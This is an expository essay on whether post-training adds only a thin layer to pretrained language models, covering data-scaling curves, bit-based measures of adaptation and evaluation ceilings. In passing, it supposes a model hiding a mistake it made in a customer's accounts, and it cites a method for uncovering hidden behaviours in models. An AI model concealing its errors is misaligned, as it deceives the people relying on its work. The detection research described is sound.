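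Leaked test questions probably don't explain the rise in maths scores, since Raghavendra and colleagues saw a similar trend on GSM1k, a privately held set of comparable problems. Longer training might explain some of the rise, because the number of updates grew from about 150 for 100 examples to 1,400 for the full maths set, even though the researchers used larger batches for larger datasets. They also report that batch size had a big effect on the smaller datasets. Without a run that holds the number of updates constant, we can't easily tell how much of the gain came from new examples.

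### Where the fitted law breaks down

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a power law for accuracy can only hold over a limited range. Suppose that b is 5, close to the 4.97 for Mistral 7B in maths, and that accuracy at 1,000 examples is 46.5%, which is what Llama 3 8B scored. Each doubling of the data then multiplies accuracy by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. The model would get 53% at 2,000 examples, 70% at 8,000 and 93% at 32,000. It would reach 100% at

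1,000 × (100 / 46.5)^5 ≈ 46,000 examples,

and 107% at 64,000. The real curve has to bend before then.

That example mixes constants from two models, but the published fits have the same problem. The maths curve for Llama 3 8B reaches 100% at about 280,000 examples. The curve for the 70B version reaches it at about 30,000, only four times the size of the training set.

Raghavendra and colleagues compare their law to the scaling laws for pretraining. Those laws usually describe an error or loss that can keep falling towards a floor indefinitely, whereas their law describes a percentage, which can't rise above 100.

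Even within the tested range, a power law is hard to tell from other slowly rising curves. A logarithmic curve, in which each doubling of the number of examples adds the same number of points, can stay within two points of the Llama 3 8B maths fit from 100 to 7,500 examples. It would reach 100% at around 3 million examples, rather than the power law's 280,000. The fit is good evidence that the model was still improving at 7,500 examples, but it is little evidence of how long the improvement would last.

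Such a rise contradicts the claim that a few examples saturate performance. It is less of a problem for a version of the hypothesis that specifies a target score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this argument in reply to Raghavendra and colleagues.

### More data or different data

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) report a rise across a much wider range of tests. They combined 19 existing benchmarks into one, SOS-Bench, with about 152,000 items covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then scored versions of Llama 3 8B that they or others had tuned on public datasets. The size of the SFT dataset was the strongest predictor of all three scores, ahead of the method of selecting examples, and they summed up the result as "more is more in alignment". Instruction following improved the most. Only the scores from a language-model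 judge, which they reported alongside SOS-Bench, did not follow the pattern.

This curve differs from Raghavendra and colleagues' in that each point is a different public dataset, whereas a data-scaling curve would use samples of different sizes from one dataset. A larger dataset may also have better responses or more varied prompts, and Feuer and colleagues name prompt diversity as the other main driver.

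Their own figures show how much the source can matter. The model tuned on UltraChat's 200,000 examples scored 41.4 on instruction following and 47.9 on safety. Magpie is more than twice as large, at 450,000 examples, but the model tuned on it scored only 36.6 and 43.9. Breadth made a difference too. A model tuned on Replete Coder, a programming collection of 2.8 million examples, scored 5.3% on coding tests, while one tuned on Bagel, a general collection of 4 million, scored 18.6%. The difference in size seems too small to explain that gap.

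There are other reasons for caution. Some of the models came from other groups, whose training settings were not always available. The correlations also weakened on every score when Feuer and colleagues added models based on Mistral 7B, although the overall trend remained.

Harada and colleagues came closer to running the missing control, since they drew their samples of 1,000 and 20,000 examples from the same datasets. They found no consistent gain in accuracy from the larger samples. They also mapped 757 tuned models by the probabilities each gave to a common set of texts. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 examples moved a model only slightly on this map, and its position depended mainly on its base model's family. They tested size on just three base models, so this doesn't overturn Feuer and colleagues' result, but it suggests that much of the "more is more" trend comes from the content of the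 larger datasets rather than their size.

### Format errors and reasoning errors

A score could rise even if the layer were thin, because the model might only be getting better at presenting its answers. To check this, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers from the base Llama 3 8B model and from three copies tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set, respectively. They had GPT-4o label the mistakes. For maths, the labels were formatting, arithmetic and reasoning, and one answer could have several.

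Formatting errors had largely disappeared by 100 training examples. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling after that, and multihop questions showed the same pattern. Someone who glanced at the 100-example model's output could easily think it had learned the task, because its wrong answers were formatted like correct ones.

Raghavendra and colleagues support this with correlations across four models. In maths, the total number of mistakes correlates with reasoning errors at an r² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and with formatting errors at 0.93. Both correlations are statistically significant by the usual test, but with so few models the gap between them means very little. Some correlation is also automatic, because each type of error is part of the total. The gap is larger for multihop questions, at 0.99 for reasoning errors and 0.83 for formatting errors,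 but that comparison also uses only four models.

The order of events is much better evidence than the correlations. If formatting errors have nearly disappeared by 100 examples, fixing them can't account for most of the improvement between 100 and 7,500. The second premise therefore holds for these two tasks, at least if "format" means the layout of an answer.

That conclusion is less secure if "format" includes a way of working. The maths solutions in the training set split each problem into sub-questions and answer them in order. A model might already be able to do each step and learn from the examples how to choose the right sub-questions. GPT-4o's labels would then show fewer reasoning errors. The real disagreement is over whether learning to choose sub-questions counts as a new ability or a better use of old ones, and labels on wrong answers can't settle it.

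### Power laws without understanding

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) uses a deliberately simple model to show that a learner that only memorizes can produce a power law. The regularity of the curves is therefore not, by itself, a sign of something profound.

Hutter's learner stores every example it sees. If an item comes up again, it recalls the stored answer, and if the item is new, it makes an error. Suppose that item i turns up with probability θᵢ. The chance that it has not appeared in the first n examples is (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected error on the next example is

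Eₙ = Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ.

Now suppose that a few items are very common and many are rare, as with words in a language. Under Zipf's law, the standard form of this pattern, the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. The error then keeps falling, roughly as n^−β with β = α/(1 + α), because there is always another rare item to store.

With α = 0.1, Hutter's formula gives this learner an accuracy of about 23% after 100 examples and 49% after 10,000, so rote learning alone produces a 2.2-fold rise. The maths curve for Llama 2 7B rises 2.3-fold over the same hundredfold increase in data.

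Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, uses a similar model to reach a more general conclusion: the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the mix of situations the learner meets, and the learner's internal structure can't be inferred from it. Novikov defines the level of learning as the probability that the learner has already mastered the next situation it meets. The same learner produces an exponential curve if all situations are equally common and a power law if their frequencies follow a power law. Equally common situations can also produce a power law if the learner finds new ones harder to master as it improves.

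Neither model describes a language model realistically. Novikov acknowledges that his has no transfer between situations and no generalization. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) argues that such simple accounts cannot explain the success of modern language models, and tries instead to derive learning curves from data with a layered structure. Llama models are certainly doing more than looking up stored maths problems, because the test problems are new. But they could still be acquiring common solution patterns first and rarer ones later, which might give a similar curve. Evidence that they learned something substantial has to come from the errors they stopped making, or from tests of what the base model could already do.

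### Facts from after the cut-off

Knowledge is easier to test than reasoning because researchers can choose facts that could not have been in the base model's pretraining data. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote 100 items about news events after March 2023, when the pretraining data for Llama 3 8B ended. Each item has a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a multihop question, such as who that artist's father is.

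They compared the base model with a copy they had first tuned on older multihop questions. They then taught both models the new facts, either by training them on the direct questions or by putting a description of the event in the prompt.

| How the model got the new facts | Base model, direct / multihop | Tuned model, direct / multihop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new facts | 8% / 12% | 32% / 27% |
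| Training on the direct questions | 65% / 37% | 81% / 55% |
| Event described in the prompt | 49% / 34% | 86% / 71% |

The direct scores after training mostly measure memorization, since the models had trained on those exact questions. The multihop scores are more informative. The base model's score rose from 12% to 37%, so it could use at least some of the new facts. This refutes the claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, which is how Raghavendra and colleagues state the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and a hundred news items are too few to contradict that weaker claim.

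The other rows fit the thin-layer view surprisingly well. Tuning on old questions raised the direct score from 8% to 32% before either model had received any new facts, so some of the answers must have been possible to guess or infer from what the base model already knew. When the event was in the prompt, the base model still got only 49% of the direct questions right, although they required little more than reading. It probably had a poor grasp of what it was supposed to do. Tuning on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 general examples raised the direct score to 58% and the multihop score from 34% to 48%. That is a real gain, but the multihop score was still well short of the 71% that the model reached after practising multihop questions.

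### Elicitation as a middle position

Lambert, who sees post-training as elicitation, agrees with Raghavendra and colleagues that it can bring large gains, and with Zhou and colleagues that most of the underlying ability comes from pretraining. In the Interconnects essay, he reports that his team raised the average evaluation score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 between two versions without changing most of the pretraining.

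Lambert argues in the essay that the superficial alignment hypothesis gives readers the wrong idea about performance. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and improve its scores on chat benchmarks, but these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. He compares the hypothesis to the belief, common in 2023, that RLHF only affected the feel of a model's answers.

The essay also addresses the strongest evidence that post-training teaches skills. A model trained on OpenMathInstruct-2, a very large set of maths examples, kept improving as the number of examples grew to 14.3 million. Lambert replies that the vast majority of the gains came near the beginning. The fitted curves above show the same pattern, with Llama 3 8B reaching more than half of its final maths accuracy within the first 100 examples. But early gains are weak evidence for elicitation, because they are also normal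 when a learner is acquiring something new. Hutter's memorizing learner starts with nothing and still improves fastest at the start.

Lambert's argument from reinforcement learning is better. Developers once tried to teach models maths with millions of worked solutions. They now let a model try different approaches to a few thousand problems, reward the correct answers and reach much higher scores. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problems, so the successful attempts must come from the model itself. Misra and colleagues' result also supports this, since eight examples with incorrect sums prepared a small model for reinforcement learning better than thousands of correct solutions did.

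Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, and says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. His working rule is that it is often safer to assume the skill was already present in pretraining. This may be sensible advice for developers, but it weakens elicitation as a theory by making it hard to refute.

Li and Liu (2026) offer a more testable version in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. Post-training counts as elicitation when it makes those behaviours more likely and as creation when it enlarges the set. The budget matters because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so without a limit nearly everything would count as accessible.

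Their mathematics shows how elicitation alone can produce a large gain. Many forms of reinforcement learning reward good responses while penalizing the model for moving away from the base model. If p₀ is a response's probability under the base model, R is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best achievable distribution gives the response a probability proportional to

p₀ · exp(R/β).

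Suppose that the base model produces a correct solution in 2% of its attempts and one particular wrong solution in 40%, and that the correct solution earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. Before training, the correct solution is one-twentieth as likely as the wrong one. After training, it is about 0.37 times as likely as the wrong one if β = 0.5, and more than seven times as likely if β = 0.2. On a benchmark, the model trained with β = 0.2 would seem to have suddenly learned to solve the problem, even though the base model had an 87% chance of producing the correct solution at least once in 100 attempts.

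This suggests testing the third premise by letting the base model try each problem many times and counting the problems it solves at least once. If it solves most of the problems that the tuned model solves, the rising curve mainly shows better reliability. If it almost never solves them, the case for creation is stronger. Raghavendra and colleagues' accuracy curves can't distinguish between the two. According to Li and Liu, the name of the training method can't either. SFT may add behaviours if its examples come from a stronger model or a long search, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what was already there.

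Li and Liu acknowledge that the boundary moves with the number of attempts allowed. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is out of reach with 100 attempts but within reach with a million. They also leave a middle ground for long tasks, such as writing a large program, where a model may manage every step but rarely complete them all without search or feedback. In such cases, whether an ability counts as new is a matter of degree.

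### Skill and conduct

A defender of the thin-layer view can accept everything up to the third premise and still reject the conclusion, because the curves mostly measure skill at tasks. If tuning on 7,500 maths problems makes a model much better at maths, that counts against the claim that capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, but it is no reason to expect the model to become more or less likely to, for example, hide a mistake it had made in a customer's accounts.

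Dong and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's skills can improve steeply while its general behaviour as an assistant stays about the same. They trained models on mixtures of general conversations, maths solutions and programming examples. In one experiment they kept only about 1,500 of the conversations and varied the amount of maths and code from 1/256 of the available data to all of it. Maths accuracy rose along almost the same curve as it did with the full set of conversations, while scores for general conversation didn't change significantly. However, those scores don't directly measure a model's values, and the programming results did depend on how much conversation was in the mixture.

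Feuer and colleagues' safety scores come closer to measuring conduct, and they also rose with dataset size, though less than instruction-following scores did. This is the best support in these studies for the full argument, but it depends on comparing different datasets. Preference tuning, which developers often use to shape conduct, had uneven effects. A second stage with about 60,000 preference examples raised safety scores by 0.4, 0.6 and 5.0 points for models first trained on three different SFT datasets.

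Skill and conduct also overlap. A model has to understand a disguised request for help with fraud before it can decline it, so better comprehension may make its behaviour safer without changing how it tends to respond to requests it understands. But a more capable model with the same bad tendencies can also do more damage.

That reply also weakens some of the evidence for a thin layer, because several published plateaus come from tests of knowledge and reasoning.

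## Measuring depth by information added

Both arguments measure post-training by the number of examples, but examples differ in length, in how much they repeat one another, and in how well the base model already predicts them.

### From examples to bits

A better unit is the bit, as used in information theory. If a model gives a text probability p, a code based on the model's predictions can store that text in about −log₂ p bits. A response with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a response with a probability of one in a million takes about 20. This formula is the SFT loss with the logarithm in base 2, so the loss on an example is also its compressed size. Long responses tend to take more bits because each token adds its own, and predictable responses take fewer.

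Redundancy also lowers the cost if the model learns along the way. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Bob has the prompts, and Alice sends him the responses one at a time, compressing each with the current model. After each response, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical. If a hundred responses follow one pattern, the early ones cost many bits and the later ones few. The total is

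Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss on example i and θᵢ₋₁ stands for the model's parameters just before it trains on that example. Bob ends up with the fully trained model, although Alice never sent him its parameters.

Counting examples and counting bits can give very different impressions of a dataset's size. The largest training set in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments has 395,000 maths examples, and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, compresses it to about 30 million bits. That is roughly 75 bits per example, or nine characters of plain text. Zhou and colleagues' examples average 750 tokens. At an assumed 2 bits per token, one of them would take as many bits as 20 of the maths examples.

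Some evidence suggests that compressed size reflects how much a model has to learn. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* that models adapt faster to datasets they already compress well. This fits Harada and colleagues' finding about low-perplexity data.

### Task complexity and adaptability

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use bits to state the superficial alignment hypothesis more precisely. They define a task by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring rule. In grade-school maths, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's overall score is its average score over the input distribution, which in this example is its accuracy.

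The complexity of a task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

This program has to be self-contained, so to solve 90% of word problems it would need to include everything required to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. It would presumably be very long. The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to tasks that a program can do with varying degrees of success.

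The next definition gives the program free access to a model's weights, θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

Now the program only has to supply what the model lacks, or whatever is needed to bring out what it already contains. The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task at that score. A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning some program of at most b bits gets it to score δ.

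In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model, but that a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to them with a small b and a high δ. This version replaces the vague words "knowledge" and "format" with two numbers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose those numbers, so they plot the trade-off between them.

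### Turning a training set into a program

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write their programs as Python scripts, treat standard software libraries as free, and supply the missing information in three ways:

- *Training data.* The program stores compressed examples. It uses the model to unpack a batch, trains the model on that batch and moves on to the next, much as Bob does. The script takes 2,832 bits and the compressed data takes the rest.
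- *Parameters.* The program stores an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model, at 16 bits per weight in the standard version.
- *A prompt.* The program stores a compressed prompt with a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts it before each question. The script takes 3,704 bits.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tuned models on 8, 16, and so on up to 32,768 examples, and on the full training sets. They plotted each tuned model's score against the length in bits of the program that stores its training data, rather than against the number of examples as in an ordinary data-scaling curve. Extra passes through the data add almost nothing to that length, since a script can reuse examples it has already unpacked.

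Prompts and adapters can go on the same plot. Vergara-Browne and colleagues keep only the programs that no other program matches or beats on both length and score. The shortest of these are mostly prompts, the middle range is mostly subsets of the training data, and the longest are mostly adapters.

### Cheap points and expensive points

The main experiments use SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3, all taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. With no adaptation, the models solve between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, the grade-school maths test used for the maths curves in the previous section. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raises Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. If this is a prompting program, as most of the shortest ones are, the script takes up 3,704 of those bits and the compressed prompt takes up the other 654.

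Further improvement takes much more information. Olmo3-32B reaches 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a single ImageNet image, and even the largest programs do not improve much on that. The first 4,358 bits added at least 42 points, or about 100 bits per point, while each of the next six points took about 190,000 bits.

| Model before post-training | GSM8K score | Program length |
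| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo3-32B | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo3-32B | 78.4% | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo3-7B | 67.6%, its best | about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) |
| SmolLM3 | 58.4%, its best | about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) |

Other tasks also need little information for large gains. On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raise Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase", all three models reach their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits.

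*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes a similar pattern from tuning randomly chosen parameters and freezing the rest. Tuning 10 to 100 parameters closed as much as half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

Measuring depth by information added makes it possible to reconcile the two sets of results. Zhou and colleagues showed that a little data can produce a good assistant, and Raghavendra and colleagues showed that accuracy keeps rising long after the first hundred examples. Both would be true if a model needed only a little added information to reach most of its score, but far more to gain the last points.

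### "Thin" needs a target score

Suppose "thin" means adaptable with at most 10,000 bits. For Olmo3-32B on GSM8K, the layer is thin at a target of 70%, because a program of under 5,000 bits is enough. At 78%, the shortest program found is about 120 times the limit. No program found in these experiments reaches 95%. So the claim that adapting this model to maths takes only a thin layer is neither true nor false until someone specifies a target score and a budget in bits.

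This dependence on a target is the basis of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' reply to the rising curves in the previous section.

The reply also makes the hypothesis easier to rescue, since a supporter can always choose a lower target. On IFEval, a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B, with no pretraining, can reach 26.6% after adaptation, presumably because even nonsense can obey an instruction to avoid commas. Reaching 25% with a short program would therefore be almost no evidence about pretraining. The definition is meant to exclude such cases by requiring the task to be complex without the model. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues cannot estimate that complexity, so their experiments test only half of the definition. GSM8K at least plausibly meets the requirement, because the randomly initialised model never got above 1.1% on it.

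The budget is just as open to choice, because whether it looks small depends on the comparison. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for a 7-billion-parameter model, its capacity is about 25 billion bits. The 5 million bits that Olmo3-7B needs for its best maths score would be only 0.02% of that capacity, but about 7,600 times the size of a 654-bit prompt.

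### Before and after post-training

Post-training greatly reduces the information needed to reach strong performance. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needs about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and about 25 million to reach its best IFEval score. Afterward, programs longer than about 10,000 bits bring little further improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

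The developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this could partly explain the drop, so they added translation and a test of textual inference to separate out the effect. The GSM8K and IFEval figures alone can't show how much of the drop would carry over to a task the developers hadn't trained on.

The comparison also doesn't account for midtraining, which comes between the two checkpoints. SmolLM3's midtraining used 3.2 trillion tokens, about 85 times the 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training. Some of the apparent effect of post-training may have come from midtraining.

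A more basic problem is that the required program would also shrink if developers taught a model an entirely new skill, because the skill would then be in its weights and a short program would be enough to use it. The drop is therefore not evidence that post-training only brings out existing abilities. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rises from 58.4% before midtraining and post-training to 82.8% after them, and no program in the study took the earlier checkpoint that far. These experiments do not support the claim that SmolLM3 needed only a little added information to reach 80%.

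### How loose the upper bounds are

The length of a known program is only an upper bound on the information needed, because a shorter program may exist. The evidence that the first points require little information is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the last ones require a lot.

SmolLM3's figure of 50 billion bits is probably a large overestimate. Storing 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about that many bits, so this program seems to store the entire tuned model. A program could instead store the training data and repeat the tuning. The full maths set compresses to about 30 million bits, less than a thousandth of that figure.

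The standard adapter programs may also be longer than necessary. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapter capacity by training on random sequences, and found that an adapter on one Qwen model stored about 2 bits per parameter. The true capacity may be higher, but if it is close to 2 bits, a program that spends 16 bits on every parameter is up to eight times as long as necessary.

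Reinforcement learning may find even shorter programs. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, of an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% with SFT. They suggest that a model trained with SFT has to store irrelevant details of the example responses along with the useful parts, while a reward indicates only whether an answer was right. With four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, the rewards carry at most 90,000 bits.

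The 15-point gain may be overstated. In a second set of results in the same work, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, which would leave a gain of less than four points for the 13-parameter version. The model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the result is closer to Vergara-Browne and colleagues' findings for models after post-training than to those for models before it. Still, their programs rely on prompts and example responses, so there is good reason to think that a search with reinforcement learning could lower some of their estimates.

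### Bits stored and bits learned

Program length can also overstate how much a model learns from its data. Suppose every training label is the result of a coin toss. A thousand labels take about 1,000 bits to store, but none of them helps the model predict the next toss.

Donoway and colleagues correct for this with a quantity they call excess description length (EDL). They start with the total cost of sending n training responses and subtract what n new responses would cost with the final model:

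EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test,

where L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. If 1,000 responses cost 200,000 bits during training and the final model still needs 150 bits for each new one, the EDL is 50,000 bits. The other 150,000 went on details that the model could not learn to predict, such as which of several equally good phrasings a writer happened to choose.

Unlike a simple count of bits, EDL may also help separate elicitation from teaching. *Bits That Count* finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. When a model already has the ability, a few bits in a single example can unlock much of its best performance. In a controlled test, Donoway and colleagues first taught models a skill such as multiplication in a different notation, which cut the information needed for the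 target task by a factor of 10 to 100.

Changes in EDL per example as the dataset grows also help distinguish elicitation from teaching. EDL per example falls steadily in elicitation but can rise at first in teaching, because some examples become useful only once the model has learned enough of the others. Format can disturb this pattern because a model learns the layout of an answer early and quickly, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the tokens of the answer itself. Their theory covers SFT, and the measured EDL depends on the training method, so it isn't a fixed property of a model or a dataset.

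### Changing only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) define superficiality by where in the network a change takes place. A language model's last layer converts its internal state into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues call knowledge superficial if changing this layer alone can supply it, on the grounds that the earlier layers relate tokens to one another.

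They tested this with Llama 2 base models and the corresponding chat models. They froze every layer of the base model except the last, then trained that layer to match the chat model's next-token probabilities. They used the chat model as the teacher, rather than new example responses, to try to keep out any knowledge that alignment had not added.

| Test (7B / 13B model) | Base model | New output layer | Chat model |
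| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K: correct | 3.7% / 6.6% | 14.0% / 22.6% | 23.0% / 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative | 34% / 23% | 66% / 55% | 68% / 71% |
| AdvBench: rated maximally harmful | 66% / 80% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The new layer eliminated the most harmful answers and supplied a little over half of the improvement in maths. In one example, the adjusted model showed its working and correctly calculated the costs of three kinds of pastry ($204, $160 and $330), but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial for safety, but not for reasoning. Results for Mistral and Qwen models were broadly similar, though the new layer supplied only about a quarter of the maths gain for Mistral and three-eighths for Qwen.

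Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear output layer can extract. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the resulting program was neither short nor accurate compared with their other programs. An output layer takes many bits to store. Llama 2 7B's, for example, has about 131 million weights, or about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. A prompt of a few hundred bits can change the computation in every layer, so a change that takes few bits to specify need not be confined to the end of the network.

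This objection weakens Chen and colleagues' conclusion about reasoning more than their conclusion about safety. The base model may still be able to produce the right sum with a suitable prompt, even if training a new output layer doesn't achieve this. But if a new output layer stops the harmful answers, then no change to the earlier layers was necessary. However, AdvBench consists of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also score 0%. The result shows that the output layer can produce refusals, but not how well it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

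### Bits for behaviour

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' estimate of 4,358 bits is for maths. They did not test safety or values such as honesty, and they call their models "adapted" rather than "aligned".

The definition could cover honesty if the scoring rule graded it, but the choice of target score would matter even more, because rare failures barely change an average. If a rule matters in one request out of 10,000, a program without it could still score 99.99%. A short program with that score would show that ordinary good behaviour takes little information to add, but not how much more information the rare cases need, or how hard the behaviour is to undo.

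*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) sets out a way to apply a related measure to behaviour. It tunes a random fraction p of a model's parameters for 100 steps, and every ten steps a language-model judge scores the target behaviour on new prompts. Dividing each score by the score from tuning all the parameters gives

R = e(M_{t,p}) / e(M_{t,1}),

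where e is the judge's score and t is the number of steps. The method then compares the result with models of similar size that are believed not to have the behaviour already. Without those controls, a behaviour that any model can learn easily could look like one that was already present in this model.

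## How evaluation ceilings flatten a curve

A data-scaling curve plots a score against the amount of training data, counted in examples or bits, and every score has a maximum. A model near this evaluation ceiling can keep improving while its curve flattens. Test items, grading scales, graders and the quality of the training responses can each impose a ceiling, and each affects the curve differently.

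### Tests that are nearly solved

Suppose each doubling of the data removes a fifth of a model's remaining errors. A model that starts at 60% correct gains 8 points from the first doubling, 6.4 from the second and 5.1 from the third. A model that starts at 95% gains 1 point and then 0.8. Both are correcting the same proportion of their errors, but the second appears to have almost stopped learning.

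Many well-known tests have little room left for the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated, meaning that the top five models score too close together for the test to rank them reliably. That count depends on their method. To stop very large tests from dominating, they calculated error bars as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so 10,000 questions counted as 100. When they used the actual number instead, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little. A test that can't separate the best models may still leave plenty of room for a newly tuned small one, so whether a ceiling flattens a curve depends on the headroom for the model being plotted.

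Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) corrected the key to a test of which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. On the 211 items whose answer changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. A faulty key can also affect mid-range scores. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an image recognition study, accepting corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%.

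*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled parts of fifteen "saturated" benchmarks so that a perfect score was possible, and found that errors in the answer key did not explain all the remaining failures. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) offers a way to find suspect questions that needs only a record of which models got which questions right. It looks for questions on which even strong models' success rate levels off below 100%.

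### Grading scales with a top mark

On a six-point helpfulness scale, an answer that deserves a 7 can't be graded higher than a 6. Suppose a model's answers vary in quality with a standard deviation of one grade, and the grader gives a 6 to every answer that deserves a 6 or more. If the model's true average rises from 4 to 8 in steps of 1, its average grade rises by 0.93, 0.68, 0.32 and 0.07.

The curve is almost straight while few answers get the top mark, then flattens as more of them do. In this example, half the answers already get it when the average grade is only 5.6, so the share of answers with the top mark is a better warning of flattening than the average.

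Zhou and colleagues measured their plateau on a scale like this. The half-grade gap they found between filtered and unfiltered training data shows only that the scale could register scores below the plateau.

### Graders that make mistakes

Suppose that a grader marks each answer right or wrong and makes a mistake at random with probability e. A model's true accuracy is p. The grader passes a correct answer with probability 1 − e and a wrong one with probability e, so the expected score is

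p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

An evaluation with error rate e gives a perfect model a score of 1 − e and multiplies every gain in true accuracy p by 1 − 2e. With a 10% error rate, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82% and a perfect model scores 90%, so a true gain of 10 points shows up as 8.

Random grading mistakes pull scores towards 50%, which makes a straight line less steep but doesn't by itself bend it. The smaller gains are harder to distinguish from sampling noise. Near the middle of the scale, detecting the same true gain takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many graded answers, where e is the error rate. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10% and four times as many at 25%.

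Real judges often make one kind of mistake more than the other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. If the judge accepts correct answers with probability q₁ and rejects wrong ones with probability q₀, the expected score is

(q₀ + q₁ − 1)p + (1 − q₀).

In one example, the judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, so its scores can only range from 30% to 90%. The scores are too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

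Researchers can reverse the distortion by solving the formula for p:

p = (score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With this judge, when true accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the raw score rises from 78% to 81%. The correction requires people to label some of the answers, so that researchers can estimate q₀ and q₁. When this judge's raw score is 30%, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labelled answers to get an interval less than ten points wide, even with unlimited test questions.

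*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge has the same error rates for every model. A model tuned on more examples may make more convincing mistakes. The judge would then accept more of its wrong answers, and the data-scaling curve could rise without any gain in accuracy. Judges that favour long or well-formatted answers cause a similar problem, since their errors aren't random.

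### Training responses no better than their author

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model trained with SFT can at best become as good as whoever wrote its example responses. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) states the limit more precisely. A model that matches its dataset perfectly produces responses of the dataset's average quality, because training gives better and worse responses equal weight.

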